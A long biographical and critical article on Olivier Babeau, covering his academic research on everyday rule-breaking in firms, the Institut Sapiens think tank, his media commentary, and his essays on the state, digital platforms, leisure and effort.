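# Olivier Babeau: professor, essayist and founder of the Institut Sapiens

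## Training, university career and academic research

Olivier Babeau is a professor of management sciences at the University of Bordeaux, an essayist, and a commentator on economic affairs in the French press and on radio and television. He also founded and chairs the Institut Sapiens, a think tank that studies how new technology affects the economy and society. Most of his audience knows him from the media rather than from his research, but his title of professor lends weight to his commentary.

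### Training

Much of the public information about Babeau's education comes from promotional profiles published by event organisers and speaker agencies. According to the fullest, London Speaker Bureau's *Olivier Babeau*, he studied at the École normale supérieure in Cachan, south of Paris (now ENS Paris-Saclay), one of the small state schools that train teachers and researchers. He also graduated from ESCP, a business school in Paris. Both are grandes écoles, selective French institutions that are separate from the ordinary universities and usually admit students by competitive examination. Les Rencontres Économiques' *Olivier Babeau*, a speaker's page from an annual economics forum, lists the same two schools.

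He also earned postgraduate degrees in economics and in philosophy, and a doctorate in management sciences (*sciences de gestion*), the French academic discipline that studies firms and other organisations. The agency describes the postgraduate degrees as *troisième cycle*, which in the old French system covered one-year diplomas as well as doctorates, so the term does not establish that he holds a doctorate in economics or philosophy.

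He is also "agrégé d'économie", meaning that he passed an agrégation, a competitive examination that recruits teachers. The best-known version leads to posts in secondary schools. A few disciplines, including economics and management, have a separate agrégation that recruits university professors and is open only to people who already hold a doctorate. London Speaker Bureau does not specify which one Babeau passed, and neither does *Olivier Babeau*, a notice in which the communications consultancy Tilder gives the same title in English. He more likely passed the school-level examination. Students at Cachan commonly prepared for it, both notices place the title before the doctorate, and a university agrégation in economics would normally have led to a chair in economics, which he does not hold. The university agrégation in management was a common route to a chair like his, but neither notice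 credits him with it.

The notices are just as brief about the doctorate, giving the discipline but no title, university or year. Its subject may plausibly have been rule-breaking in management consulting firms, which he was writing about at Université Paris-Dauphine in 2006 and 2007, using fieldwork on the scale of a doctoral project. However, the catalogue entries for these papers and articles don't link them to a thesis.

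### University posts

Dauphine is a selective public university in Paris that specialises in management and economics. Babeau's *La transgression ordinaire des règles dans cabinets de conseil en management* (2006) and several of his 2007 papers list the university's management research centre as his affiliation, so the evidence for his link with Dauphine does not come only from the speaker notices.

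By 2011 Babeau was a professor at Paris VIII University and an associate researcher in a laboratory at Dauphine. He gave both affiliations in *Déviance ordinaire, innovation et gestion* (2011), an article he wrote with Jean-François Chanlat, a professor at Dauphine. The promotional notices omit Paris VIII and go straight from Dauphine and Sciences Po to Bordeaux.

He had moved to Bordeaux by November 2019. The jury page of Seccia's doctoral thesis in management, *Relation de conseil à l'entreprise. Attributs clés et typologie* (2019), lists him as a professor at the IAE de Bordeaux, the university's management school. He was one of two *rapporteurs*, the professors whose written reports determine whether a candidate may defend. The thesis dealt with relations between consultants and their clients, Babeau's own subject a dozen years earlier. Chanlat also sat on the jury.

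Babeau's teaching at Sciences Po, a selective Paris institution for political and social sciences, is the least well-documented entry on the list. London Speaker Bureau and Tilder both say he taught there, but give no dates, rank or course. Sciences Po employs many outside lecturers, so he may not have held a permanent post.

### Research on everyday rule-breaking

In his research papers from these years, Babeau repeatedly examined why firms carry on, and perhaps even work better, when people break rules every day and everyone knows it. In the 2006 paper he argued that management scholars had paid too little attention to this "ordinary transgression", as he called it, which is minor and universal but plays a real part in how an organisation runs.

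Babeau studied how management consultants bend the promises of confidentiality they make to their clients, who are sometimes direct competitors. In *Les pratiques transgressives des consultants au service de la fabrique de la stratégie*, an article in the *Revue française de gestion*, Babeau (2007) argued that small breaches let semi-confidential information circulate, making the consultant an underground go-between. He concluded that managers make better strategic decisions because they learn from other firms' practices. A companion paper in English, *Management Consultants As Sensitive Information Hawkers Serving Firm'S Competition* (Babeau, 2007), states more directly that competitors receive the information. It adds that the leaked information is useful, but not so sensitive that it threatens the existence of the firm it came from.

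Babeau's *La fabrique de la stratégie comme une activité schizophrène* (2007), written with Damon Golsorkhi, gives the best description of the material behind this work: a year of participant observation at one consulting firm, in which a researcher works inside the organisation under study, and 50 semi-structured interviews with consultants and clients. Babeau and Golsorkhi interpret this material using the ideas of the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, for whom a social order lasts largely because the people in it take its rules for granted. They argue that strategy-making aims to change a firm's routines but can do so only while existing relations of domination stay in place, and that consultants help by lending legitimacy to what the manager wants to do. The use of Bourdieu may surprise readers of Babeau's later free-market essays.

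Such evidence supports only part of the claim about confidentiality. A year inside a firm is a good way to learn that consultants pass information on and how they justify it to themselves. Interviews with clients can show whether managers find the information useful. It is much harder to establish this way whether decisions improve, because that would require comparing these clients with firms that did not get the information, and assessing how the leak harmed the client it came from. "Does not threaten the firm's existence" is also a low bar, since a company could lose much of its advantage over a rival and still survive.

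The 2011 article with Chanlat is the most developed statement of the general theory. It contains no new fieldwork. Babeau and Chanlat reconstruct the ideas of Norbert Alter, a French sociologist of innovation, and ask how management researchers can use them. They first distinguish ordinary transgression from deviance as the American sociologist Howard Becker described it, in which people come to see themselves as deviants and others stigmatise them. Bank employees who adjust the value dates on an account so that a customer does not lose money are engaged in ordinary transgression, because they break a rule to do their job properly.

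An organisation's rules assign a place to everything in it, but nobody can assign a place in advance to an innovation that does not exist yet. Anything really new therefore arrives as disorder, and someone has to step outside the rules to introduce it. If the innovation succeeds, management eventually writes it into a new rule, and the cycle starts again.

The arrangement suits the organisation better than the employee. Management tacitly approves of the breach but keeps the rule, so whoever broke it takes the blame if something goes wrong. Alter found that people who live with this risk grow weary. He also described the play-acting that makes the contradiction bearable, as in a training session where staff had to say whether they would rather be efficient bees or useless drones. Trainers and trainees all knew which answer was expected, and knew that everyone else did too.

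Babeau and Chanlat have reservations about this. Alter recommends, among other things, that managers support deviance, but Babeau and Chanlat ask how a manager could openly recognise a breach without changing the rule, which would mean it was no longer a breach. They also object that the cycle of old rule, breach and new rule cannot explain rules that nobody ever follows but management keeps reaffirming, such as a strict official procedure for recruitment decisions. They suggest that management keeps such rules partly because groups inside the firm also use rules as weapons against each other, which can make a rule worth keeping even when nobody obeys it.

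They do not explain how to tell a useful breach from a dangerous one. They raise the difficulty themselves with the case of Jérôme Kerviel, the Société Générale trader whose unauthorised positions cost the bank 4.9 billion euros in 2008. In their view, his conduct grew out of a kind of rule-breaking that was common on trading floors. The gap is serious because the tests for an ordinary transgression are that it is widespread, daily and familiar to everyone, and a bad habit can meet all three. The consultants' leaks show a related weakness. The bank clerk breaks a rule for the good of the customer and, indirectly, of the bank, whereas a consultant who passes on a confidence helps one client at another's expense.

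In his 2011 book *La transgression ordinaire*, Babeau argued that some rule-breaking is both inevitable and indispensable to a well-run organisation. He wrote the book for management students, working managers and anyone else curious about how organisations really function. He had already complained, in a 2008 article for the journal *Gestion 2000*, that management textbooks ignore the gap between the work an organisation prescribes and the work people really do.

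His own textbook, *Le management expliqué par l'art* ("Management explained through art"), followed in 2013 from Ellipses, a Paris textbook publisher. It is listed among his books on a second speaker's page, Les Rencontres Économiques' *Olivier Babeau*. The title's pairing of management with art fits the argument he had made with Chanlat two years earlier, that management researchers are by vocation smugglers of knowledge from other disciplines. From 2016 his books were mostly essays for general readers.

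### Economist or professor of management

Babeau's chair is in management, although London Speaker Bureau introduces him as an "économiste", as French media commonly do. The Conseil national des universités, the national body that oversees university careers in France, places economics in section 5 and management in section 6. Babeau and Chanlat wrote explicitly as members of section 6. They defined their field as the study of how the means people use in productive activity connect with the results, and of the conditions under which organised action succeeds, with the aim of giving managers usable advice. An economist is more likely to study prices, employment, taxation or growth, usually with formal models or statistics covering a whole market or population.

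Although Babeau is a professor of management sciences, there are reasonable grounds for calling him an economist. He has postgraduate training in economics and an agrégation that his biographers describe as in economics, and broadcasters invite him to discuss economic news. One of the two Rencontres Économiques pages also lists him as an associate member of the Cercle des économistes, which runs the forum, although the other gives only his position at the Institut Sapiens. "Economist" is not a protected title in France, and it fits more easily in a television caption than "professor of management sciences".

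"Economist" is a fair description of his training and of what he talks about, and misleads only if listeners think he has done research on the economy as a whole. The academic work described above is based on observation, interviews and sociological theory, and none of it estimates the effect of a tax, a pension reform or a new technology on jobs. He draws on his own research when he talks about how firms function, why staff ignore procedures or what consultants are really for. On public spending or the labour market, he relies on other people's research, which he is well trained to read, and his arguments are only as strong as the evidence he cites.

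### Speechwriting

According to London Speaker Bureau, Babeau was also a speechwriter ("plume") for a minister, a prime minister and several presidential candidates. The agency places this work after his teaching at Dauphine and Sciences Po. Tilder gives the same list, but neither source names the politicians or gives a date.

The two notices are so similar in wording that they probably come from a single text, perhaps supplied by Babeau himself, and they should count as one source. That is no reason to disbelieve them. Speechwriters seldom sign their work, and an adviser who drafts a few speeches during a campaign may leave no public trace. But without names or dates, it is unclear whether he had a full-time post in a minister's office or helped occasionally, and which party's candidates he worked for. It would be rash to infer his political loyalties from this work.

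## The Institut Sapiens and his work as a media commentator

Babeau, who previously wrote speeches for other people, publishes arguments under his own name at the Institut Sapiens, alongside lawyers, executives and academics whom the institute presents as its experts.

### Founding and aims

The Institut Sapiens started in 2017 or early 2018. According to a note published with *L'Europe à la croisée des chemins* (2018), Babeau launched it with Laurent Alexandre and Dominique Calmels, in partnership with a research chair on human capital at the University of Bordeaux. The paper came out in June and was the first in the institute's series on the European Union. Alexandre trained as a surgeon, founded the health website Doctissimo and became one of France's best-known writers on AI. He and Babeau published a book together in 2025. Calmels had been finance director for France and the Benelux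 countries at the consulting group Accenture.

Motherbase's *Institut Sapiens*, an entry in an online directory of organisations, reproduces what reads like the launch announcement ("we are creating the first French think tech"). The announcement mentions Babeau and Calmels but not Alexandre. He may have joined slightly later, or the other two may have written the text without him. Either way, Babeau did not start the institute alone, though readers of his speaker notices might think he did.

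The announcement opens with the slogan "Pour que l'avenir ait besoin de nous" ("So that the future needs us"), which looks like a reply to "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a well-known 2000 essay by the American computer scientist Bill Joy. The founders wanted to put humans back at the centre of digital technology and define their role in a society it was disrupting.

Babeau named this programme in his *Manifeste du second humanisme* ("Manifesto of the second humanism"), which the institute published on its website in 2018. Les Rencontres Économiques lists the manifesto on his speaker's page and sums up his lectures of the period in one idea, that humanity has to fight for its place as machines advance.

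Babeau explains his alarm more clearly in his opening essay for *Ce qu'il faut attendre de cette nouvelle année* (Babeau, Brédon and colleagues, 2019), a collection of forecasts for the year ahead published the next January. He describes a world that is losing its middle. In the economy, the platform with the most visitors collects the most data, serves advertisers best and so attracts still more visitors, until other firms have to pay it to reach their own customers. In the labour market, AI easily takes over every task confined to a single field. Workers who complement it become overpaid and sought after, while the rest find their skills useless. An office worker could once hope to become a manager, he writes, but an unemployed driver has very little chance of becoming a data scientist. In politics, social networks compete for attention and reward whatever departs furthest from received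 opinion.

Babeau then applies this to the *gilets jaunes* (yellow vests), the protest movement that had begun two months earlier over fuel prices. He first interprets it as the cry of people who used to be in the middle of society and can see themselves falling. A few pages later he complains that the protesters hate taxes but want a bigger state, and that they lament their purchasing power although the national statistics office reports that it is growing. He concludes that their movement has more to do with emotion than with objective fact. These two readings are hard to reconcile, because if the middle really is disappearing, the protesters had noticed something true that average purchasing power does not capture. He grants that some grievances have a basis, but the one he singles out is heavy taxation, which his account of platforms and AI does not explain.

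The institute's biographical line beside the essay shows that he was already a professor at Bordeaux in January 2019. It also describes him as "agrégé d'économie et de gestion", which is close to the official name of the school-level examination.

### Organisation and money

The institute describes itself as a non-profit organisation. It has members and a board, and the employment lawyer Guillaume Brédon sat on the board in 2019. By 2022 it had organised its work into seven "observatories", on subjects such as AI and ethics, health, and work and skills. Outside experts write many of the papers, so it can cover many subjects with few employees. Motherbase lists it as having two to ten staff but also estimates 19, and both figures are rough.

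Its finances are much less clear. When it described itself in print in 2018, 2019 and 2022, the institute gave no budget and named no donors. It mentioned members, but not what they pay or whether they include companies. *L'institut Sapiens*, a page by aivancity, a private AI school near Paris, describes plans for joint courses on AI and the environment but doesn't mention money either. These documents don't show whether firms with a stake in the institute's subjects pay for its work.

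### The forecast for 2022

Every January the institute's leaders and experts publish their expectations for the year, which readers can later check. *2022 vu par l'Institut Sapiens* (Babeau, Calmels and colleagues, 2022) was written when the Covid pandemic seemed to be ending and a presidential election was three months away. Babeau called his contribution "2022, année folle ?", after the *années folles*, the French name for the Roaring Twenties.

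Babeau argues from history that great crises have always had two effects once they are over. People idealise the time before, as they did with the Belle Époque, which came to look like a golden age only because the First World War had ended it. They also make up for what they missed with a burst of spending, invention and social change. The 1920s followed the war, and the Renaissance, the printing press, the growth of towns and the end of feudalism followed the Black Death. He writes that this rebound changes the world more than the crisis itself does.

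Babeau tells readers to expect "everything" ("tout") from 2022. He dismisses advocates of degrowth, who want rich countries to produce and consume less, as people who treated their hopes as forecasts. He argues that the appetite for trade, comfort and industrial goods has not weakened, and that science will go on producing astonishing technologies.

The essay ends with a warning. Babeau asks what discipline people should impose on themselves when entertainment is always available. He adds that a world that is abolishing its limits, with plans for Mars colonies, the metaverse and transhumanism, needs rules, roots and counter-powers.

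The year went differently. France lifted most of its Covid restrictions in March, and people travelled and went out again. But Russia had invaded Ukraine in February, energy prices soared, and French consumer prices rose by about 5 percent on average over the year. The economy grew by roughly 2.5 percent, after nearly 7 percent in 2021, so most of the rebound had already happened when Babeau wrote. He was right about technology in general, but his examples do not include generative AI, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

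The grounds for his forecast were weak, though he can't fairly be blamed for failing to predict a war. Printing reached Europe about a century after the Black Death, so the plague is a poor guide to the next twelve months. He also picks only crises that suit his argument. The same First World War was followed by hyperinflation in Germany, and the financial crisis of 2008 left much of Europe with years of weak growth. His forecast also covered "everything" and gave no figure, which makes it almost impossible to prove wrong.

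Two of his colleagues did better in the same collection. Calmels listed inflation, higher borrowing costs and geopolitical tensions that could raise the price of imports. Bernard Cadeau, who had run the estate-agency network Orpi for 18 years, expected home sales to fall short of the 1.2 million reached in 2021 and warned that a sharp rise in interest rates could stall the market. Sales slipped to about 1.1 million in 2022 and fell much further in 2023, after rates had risen. Both had held jobs that required them to watch the cost of credit, while Babeau was writing a cultural essay.

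### The price of absenteeism

The title of one report from the institute's first years gives the annual cost of absenteeism as 108 billion euros, which was then between 4 and 5 percent of French GDP. The report's author, Laurent Cappelletti, holds a chair at the Conservatoire national des arts et métiers, a public institution for adult higher education, and is a director of Iséor, a management research centre.

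Iséor is known for calculating "hidden costs", losses that a firm's accounts do not show separately. When an employee is absent, for example, the firm may pay for overtime or a temporary replacement, a supervisor spends the morning rearranging shifts, and some work is late or badly done. Researchers interview people inside the firm, price each of these consequences and add them up. In presenting Cappelletti, Babeau and colleagues noted that he had worked with some 400 organisations by 2019.

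This is a sensible way to show one employer what absence costs. It is less reliable for a national total, because firms that call in researchers may have worse problems than firms that don't, and a small error per employee becomes billions when multiplied across the workforce. France also couldn't save the full 108 billion euros by managing staff better, because people fall ill, and some of them would cost their employers more by coming to work. Think tanks like such figures partly because they fit in a newspaper headline, usually without these reservations.

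### The Rencontres des Sablons

Babeau also promotes think tanks in general. With Jean-Christophe Fromantin, the mayor of Neuilly-sur-Seine, he founded the Rencontres des Sablons, an annual forum where the main French think tanks present their work. London Speaker Bureau describes the two as co-chairs, but in a brochure for prospective partners, Institut Sapiens (2023) said that Fromantin presided over the forum and Babeau over its scientific committee.

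In the brochure, Babeau argues that think tanks barely existed in France thirty years ago and have since become important centres of thought, but that too few people know their work because no major event is devoted to it. Fromantin wants the event to be a fixture that public and private decision-makers cannot miss, and he chose to hold it in winter in the country's "economic capital".

In 2026, Babeau was one of nine speakers at a round table of think tanks and related bodies at a summit on impact measurement in Paris, according to *Tilder brings together France's leading think tanks* (Tilder, 2026). Each speaker presented a report chosen for a joint book, *Après le chaos, l'avenir* ("After chaos, the future"). The president of Tilder, a public relations consultancy, chaired the discussion, and the firm was also a partner in the book.

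### Press and television

According to Tilder's profile, Babeau writes columns for the business daily *Les Echos*, the conservative daily *Le Figaro* and *L'Opinion*, which favours free markets. The profile also lists *Franc-Tireur*, a weekly that campaigns against extremes on both sides, so not all his outlets are on the economic right. He is also a columnist on the rolling-news channels BFM TV and LCI, and other television programmes regularly invite him to comment on economic news. London Speaker Bureau also lists radio work. Neither source gives dates for these roles.

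The January forecasts give a fair idea of his economic views. In 2019 he listed tariff barriers, border fences and boarded-up shop windows among the "walls" going up around the world, and he described French taxation as suffocating. In 2022 he defended growth and industrial society against their critics. These positions are liberal in the French sense, meaning they favour free markets and a smaller state. He supports them with references to Dante, Hegel and Mycenaean fortifications more often than with data.

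His position on regulating AI is less clear. London Speaker Bureau, on a page that already lists his 2025 book on effort, *L'Ère de la flemme*, offers a talk in which he presents AI as a threat to whole occupations and to people's intellectual independence. He also argues that it upsets existing ideas of who is responsible for what and calls for ethical, political and educational reflection. People who want strict licensing of AI models and people who want no new law at all could both agree with all of that. His 2022 essay asks for rules but names no statute or regulator, and its one concrete question is about self-discipline. In 2019 he described how platforms come to dominate a market but did not propose breaking them up.

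### Independence and the charge of lobbying

Critics of French think tanks object that when a company funds an institute whose expert calls for lower taxes on the evening news, viewers take the proposal for research, whereas they would recognise the company's interest if it asked directly. The Observatoire des multinationales, a group that investigates large companies, examined the links between think tanks, business and public officials in a report on the ten French think tanks with the largest budgets. It pointed out, for instance, that the founder of the insurer Axa created the Institut Montaigne, one of the best known. Its findings are not evidence about Sapiens in particular. The Haut-commissariat à la Stratégie et au Plan, the French government's planning body, takes a milder view in a study of think tanks in Brussels, treating them as both a useful resource for decision-makers and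 vehicles of influence.

The institute calls itself "independent and non-partisan". In 2018 and 2019, its standard description did not include "non-partisan" and said that its vocation was to "weigh on" economic and social debate. By 2022, its stated aim was to "shed light on" that debate.

Some of its early papers were political. The June 2018 paper on Europe advises the "progressive camp", with President Emmanuel Macron as its figurehead, on how to campaign in the 2019 European elections, and proposes a programme that includes freezing EU enlargement and bringing national tax systems closer together. In the 2019 forecasts, the energy specialist Philippe Charlez attacks the leaders of the radical left and the far right and calls on readers to "save Private Macron". "Non-partisan" may still be accurate if it means that no party controls the institute, but it would be misleading if taken to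 mean that the institute had no political preferences.

The best evidence of business interests is in the authors' own biographies. Charlez was advising the communications director of a large oil group when he wrote that piece. Barely a year after stepping down as head of Orpi, Cadeau warned in his 2019 contribution against heavier taxes on property and inheritance, and reported that rent controls frightened people in the market. In *Le mur énergétique français*, Coindreau (2024), who had a career in construction and in the private financing of public infrastructure, blames thirty years of political mistakes for France's energy problems.

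The institute prints these facts beside each author's name, so readers can take them into account. The facts do not show that anyone paid for a conclusion. Cadeau's years in the property trade gave him an interest in housing policy, but probably also made him a better forecaster than Babeau. Some contributors ask for things no business lobby would put first. In the 2022 collection, Nathalie Chusseau, an economics professor at Lille, wants the state to expand second-chance schools and a public support scheme for young people who are neither working nor studying.

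Under French law, whether a think tank counts as a lobbyist depends on the case. In 2023 the authority that oversees transparency in public life issued guidelines that treated think tanks as lobbyists on principle and required them to report their activities. A think tank challenged the guidelines before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, and won. The court's summary, *On principle, think tanks cannot be considered lobbyists*, limits that rule to think tanks with no identified interest behind them. Applying that test to the Institut Sapiens would require knowing who funds it.

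## The essays from 2016 to early 2025: the state, digital inequality, leisure and effort

Babeau held free-market views before the Institut Sapiens was founded, so he did not get them from its donors. He set them out in a political fable in 2016 and a polemic in 2017. In his later essays, he examines what digital technology does to people who are free to use it as they like, a question that is harder to reconcile with those views.

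### Three political essays

In *La Nouvelle Ferme des animaux* ("The new animal farm", 2016), Babeau borrows the setting of George Orwell's *Animal Farm*, where the animals' revolution ends in the pigs' tyranny. He warns that a state that promises to look after everyone can also take away a society's freedom. In *L'Horreur politique* ("The political horror", 2017), subtitled "the state against society", he claims that the state has come to live at the expense of the people it should serve. Both books are liberal in the French sense.

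*Éloge de l'hypocrisie* ("In praise of hypocrisy", 2018) defends the small pretences that allow people to live together against the demand that everyone be open about everything. It is liberal in an older sense, because it protects private life from public morality. It also resembles his academic work on firms, where a rule that nobody obeys can still be useful, though everyone affirms it.

### *Le nouveau désordre numérique*: how digital technology divides

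The title of *L'Horreur politique*, Babeau's 2017 critique of the state, reverses that of *L'Horreur économique*, a 1996 bestseller in which the essayist Viviane Forrester argued that society kept up a myth of jobs for all. Babeau (2020) partly agreed with her in *Le nouveau désordre numérique* ("The new digital disorder"), which argued that new technology prolongs and deepens the malaise she had described. The book expands his 2019 essay on the disappearing middle.

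His explanation starts with distance, because a firm can grow only as large as its market, and slow transport kept markets small for most of history. In the eighteenth century, a return voyage from Saint-Malo to the French trading post at Pondicherry took two years. Canals and container ships widened the market, and the joint-stock company let firms raise the capital to serve it. A digital service has no distance to cover. Once a firm has paid to develop the service, supplying it to another customer also costs almost nothing, a property Babeau calls scalability.

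Network effects then determine which network wins. Babeau relies on Metcalfe's law, which holds that the usefulness of a network grows with the square of the number of its users. Five telephones allow ten connections, twelve allow 66, and n allow n(n − 1)/2. Each user makes the service more attractive to the next, so the largest network ends up with nearly the whole market. Babeau mistakenly calls the growth in usefulness exponential, which would be far faster. The formula also counts all possible connections, and someone who joins a network of two billion strangers will never want most of them, so the tendency towards a single dominant network is real but weaker than the formula suggests.

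As in the 2019 essay, the winning firm stands between other businesses and their customers. The book adds feudal terms, calling consumers who trade their data for free services "serfs" and the businesses "vassals". One change to a ranking algorithm can make a vassal disappear from the screen. The platform spends part of its profits on removing challengers. Babeau counts 214 companies that Google had bought since 1998, for a total of 30.7 billion dollars.

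This is an unusual argument for a liberal. The most radical free-marketeers would reply that a monopoly does no harm as long as newcomers can challenge it, and that every dominant firm eventually falters. Babeau accepts that this was true in the past, but doubts that it still is when the dominant firm can buy or crush any challenger.

Babeau suggests that Facebook's defensive tactics may explain why no major new social network had emerged since Snapchat in 2011. But TikTok already had nearly 700 million monthly users by the summer of 2020, shortly before Les Rencontres Économiques expected his book to appear, and it passed a billion a year later. He also quotes a forecast that Google and Facebook would raise their joint share of online advertising from 70 percent in 2020 to 78 percent in 2024. In the United States, which may be a narrower market than he had in mind, the research firm Insider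 Intelligence estimated that their share fell below half in 2022. The giants do face competition, but mostly from other large companies. Amazon took much of the share that Google and Facebook lost, and TikTok had the money of a large Chinese parent company behind it.

Babeau's best evidence on concentration comes from *The Great Reversal* (2019), by the economist Thomas Philippon. Citing the book, he writes that the pre-tax margins of large American firms rose from about 10 percent in the 1980s to 20 percent, and in some cases more than 30. Taxes took more than half of such firms' operating profits in 1950 and 23 percent in the 2010s. He also cites a 2018 report in which the International Monetary Fund worried that dominant firms would invest less and leave employees a smaller share of what they produce.

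But Philippon's explanation fits Babeau's thesis poorly. He blames lax merger control, barriers to entry and lobbying, in health care and telecoms as much as in technology. He also found that European markets had become more competitive than American ones, although Europeans use the same search engines and phones. This suggests that the cause is American policy more than digital technology. Babeau reports Philippon's causes and admits that technology would then be no exception, but he does not change his thesis.

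He handles two other economists in much the same way. Philippe Aghion and his co-authors traced concentration to the falling cost of entering new markets, which lets the most innovative firms expand. Babeau cites this more optimistic account without discussing how it differs from his own. He also presents a 2019 article by Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago as confirming that market power harms the wider economy. Much of that article, whose title includes the words "open questions", covers conflicting evidence.

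The argument is weakest where it moves from firms to people. Babeau subtitled the book "How digital makes inequality explode", and in *#BetterWeb 05* (2021), a video interview for Qwant, a French search engine that competes with Google, he applied the thesis to economic, social and political inequality. But profit margins do not measure household incomes. The French statistics office, INSEE, tracks income inequality after taxes and benefits with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has it all. It stayed between roughly 0.28 and 0.31 from the late 1990s to 2019, while the platforms grew from almost nothing. Babeau could answer, perhaps rightly, that French redistribution hides the damage or that he means a division of status and prospects, but inequality in French incomes after taxes and benefits did not "explode" in that period.

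The book won the Prix Turgot, which the alumni association of the Institut de haute finance, a Paris finance school, gives for books on financial economics. London Speaker Bureau dates the award to 2022, but the jury would need to confirm this, because that is late for a book published in 2020 and the agency also gives 2022 for Babeau's other prize. The Académie des sciences morales et politiques awarded him that prize, the Zerilli-Marimò, in 2022 for his work as a whole. The academy reserves it for work that brings out the role of the liberal economy in human progress, a description that fits his early essays better than his book about digital serfdom.

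### *La tyrannie du divertissement*: a history of free time

After describing how platforms capture attention, Babeau (2023) argued in *La tyrannie du divertissement* ("The tyranny of entertainment") that people in rich countries have more free time than anyone before them and do not know what to do with it. He defines free time as what remains after paid work, household chores and bodily needs.

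Babeau opens the book with his father, an economics professor who had come to Paris alone at fourteen and who told his children to take a book and read whenever they complained of boredom. He calls this the recipe for his father's success, so the anecdote contains the book's thesis.

The history begins with hunter-gatherers. Babeau, following the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins, reports that they spent four or five hours a day getting and preparing food, and that an adult among the San of southern Africa worked the equivalent of about two days a week. They slept, visited and gossiped the rest of the time. He does not count this as leisure in the modern sense, because nobody was ever alone and group life filled every hour.

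Farming ended the arrangement about ten thousand years ago. It fed more people on less land and let families have children more often, but feeding the extra people used up the gain and required still more work. Babeau compares it to Faust's pact and thinks digital technology offers the same bargain. Settled societies also accumulated wealth and split into classes, and idleness became a privilege of the upper classes.

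His comparison between hunter-gatherers and modern workers is weaker than it looks. He sets the foragers' hours against a working day of at least seven hours, but leaves out the shopping, cooking and cleaning that modern workers do after work, which by his own definition is not free time either. Richard Lee, the anthropologist who did the best-known fieldwork on the San's working hours, later added tool-making and housework to his count and got a little over forty hours a week.

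Babeau is more careful about pre-industrial Europe. He counts 80 to 85 days a year without work, made up of Sundays and religious feasts, and about 70 more on which people stopped early. He concludes that the yearly pattern of work and rest was not very different from that of an employee today with weekends and five weeks' holiday. But the working day ranged from eight and a half hours in winter to fourteen in summer.

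### Three kinds of leisure

Babeau divides the uses of free time into three kinds according to their purpose. Aristocratic leisure maintains a person's place in the group. A courtier at a ball or a duchess dining out was defending a rank, and the obligations were so strict that only illness or death excused an absence. Studious leisure, which he calls by the Greek word *skholè*, the root of "school", is for self-improvement. Popular leisure is for immediate pleasure, and its only function is to pass the time.

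He ranks studious leisure first. His reason comes from the Greek idea of *enkrateia*, or self-mastery through effort, which he explains as a kind of saving. A person who puts off an easy pleasure to train the mind or body gets a finer one later. Someone who has learned to follow counterpoint, for example, enjoys music that others can't hear properly. The argument is about enjoyment as much as virtue, and it is more appealing than a moral objection to television.

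The labels do not match social classes exactly. By Babeau's definition, villagers who kept up appearances before their neighbours practised aristocratic leisure. He quotes Proust's remark that the truly illiterate were society people, not electricians. At the Athenian festival of Dionysus, up to 17,000 spectators, including slaves and foreigners, watched three days of tragedies, so a popular audience could share a demanding pastime.

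### Why free time is supposed to separate classes

According to Babeau, entertainment has absorbed nearly all free time, and the people who resist it pull ahead. He tells his students that since they all attend the same lectures and take the same exams, employers will choose between them on what else they did, such as sport, a job, an association or a serious interest. A habit that starts in childhood builds up over decades, and apps designed to hold attention make it harder to start one. He grants that inequality has many causes but maintains that many of them come together in how people use their free time, and that egalitarian scruples stop people from seeing this.

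Sociologists have long studied the link between leisure and social position. Barrere (2011) reviewed a large French survey of children's leisure that examined how families pass on tastes and social position. Pierre Bourdieu, whose ideas Babeau had used in his research on consultants, made cultural taste central to his account of class. Babeau now objects that Bourdieu treats refinement as a cynical means of domination. He prefers the sociologist Norbert Elias's view that a group with time on its hands naturally develops finer distinctions, and that exclusion is mostly a side effect. This disagreement is about motives and doesn't change the disadvantage of a child who grows up without books.

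Some of what Babeau attributes to self-discipline may also be due to money. *De la distinction par des petits riens* (Messulam, 2019), a review of Elizabeth Currid-Halkett's book on the American "aspirational class", describes how well-off families set themselves apart by spending on health cover, pensions and education, including primary schools that can cost 10,000 dollars a year. Parents who can't afford those fees will not make up the difference by using their phones less.

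The general trend supports Babeau. *La chair est triste hélas ! et j'ai lu tous les livres* (de Mazenod, 2026) cites the French digital barometer for 2025, in which people reported about four hours of personal screen time a day. It also cites American figures showing that the share of 13-year-olds who read for pleasure almost every day fell from 27 to 14 percent between 2012 and 2023. These averages can't show whether the gap between social classes is widening.

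Elfe, a French study that follows children born in 2011, comes closer. In *Temps d'écran de 2 à 5 ans et demi chez les enfants de la cohorte nationale Elfe* (2023), Poncet and colleagues found that parents reported an average of 56 minutes of screen time a day at age two and an hour and 34 minutes at five and a half. Children whose mothers had less schooling had more screen time, as Babeau would expect.

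Yang and colleagues, in *Associations of screen use with cognitive development in early childhood* (2023), analysed nearly 14,000 children from the same study. Children with more screen time had lower cognitive scores at three and a half and at five and a half, but the difference became small after adjusting for family circumstances and lifestyle. Having the television on during meals at age two was associated with weaker language, regardless of total screen time. These observational data on young children do not rule out larger effects in teenagers, but they suggest that screen time largely reflects differences between families and causes them only to a limited degree.

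The sociologist Antonio Casilli makes a more political objection to this way of thinking, though he does not direct it at Babeau. Casilli (2024), in *Digital ‘detox’ is a form of class privilege*, argues that "addiction" is the wrong word for what happens online. Platforms turn their users into unpaid workers who produce data, and in his view the constant demand for that work erodes people's cognitive skills more than any failure of critical thinking does. Babeau made nearly the same point in 2020 when he spoke of serfs, but by 2023 he was advising readers, in a subtitle, not to let leisure spoil their lives and their children's. That advice is sensible for families with the time and money to follow it, but it does not change the platforms.

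### *L'Ère de la flemme*: comfort, effort and AI

In *L'Ère de la flemme* ("The age of laziness", early 2025), Babeau extends the argument from free time to effort in general. *Flemme* is the everyday French word for not feeling like doing something. According to London Speaker Bureau, he argues in his talk on the subject that effort becomes suspect in a society of comfort and instant service, that people grow less able to persevere, learn, work and commit themselves, and that ease makes them lazy intellectually and morally as well as physically.

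His 2020 book explains most clearly how this could happen. Human appetites evolved when food was scarce and took a lot of energy to obtain, so it made sense to eat whatever was available. In a sedentary person with a full refrigerator, the same appetites lead to obesity, which he reports rose from 8.5 to 15.7 percent of French adults between 1997 and 2018. Babeau argued then that information was following the same pattern as food. By the same reasoning, people's instinct to save effort did no harm while life still forced them to make some. Deliveries and streaming remove the physical effort and the waiting. AI can remove the thinking too, which is why he worries about its effect on people's intellectual independence.

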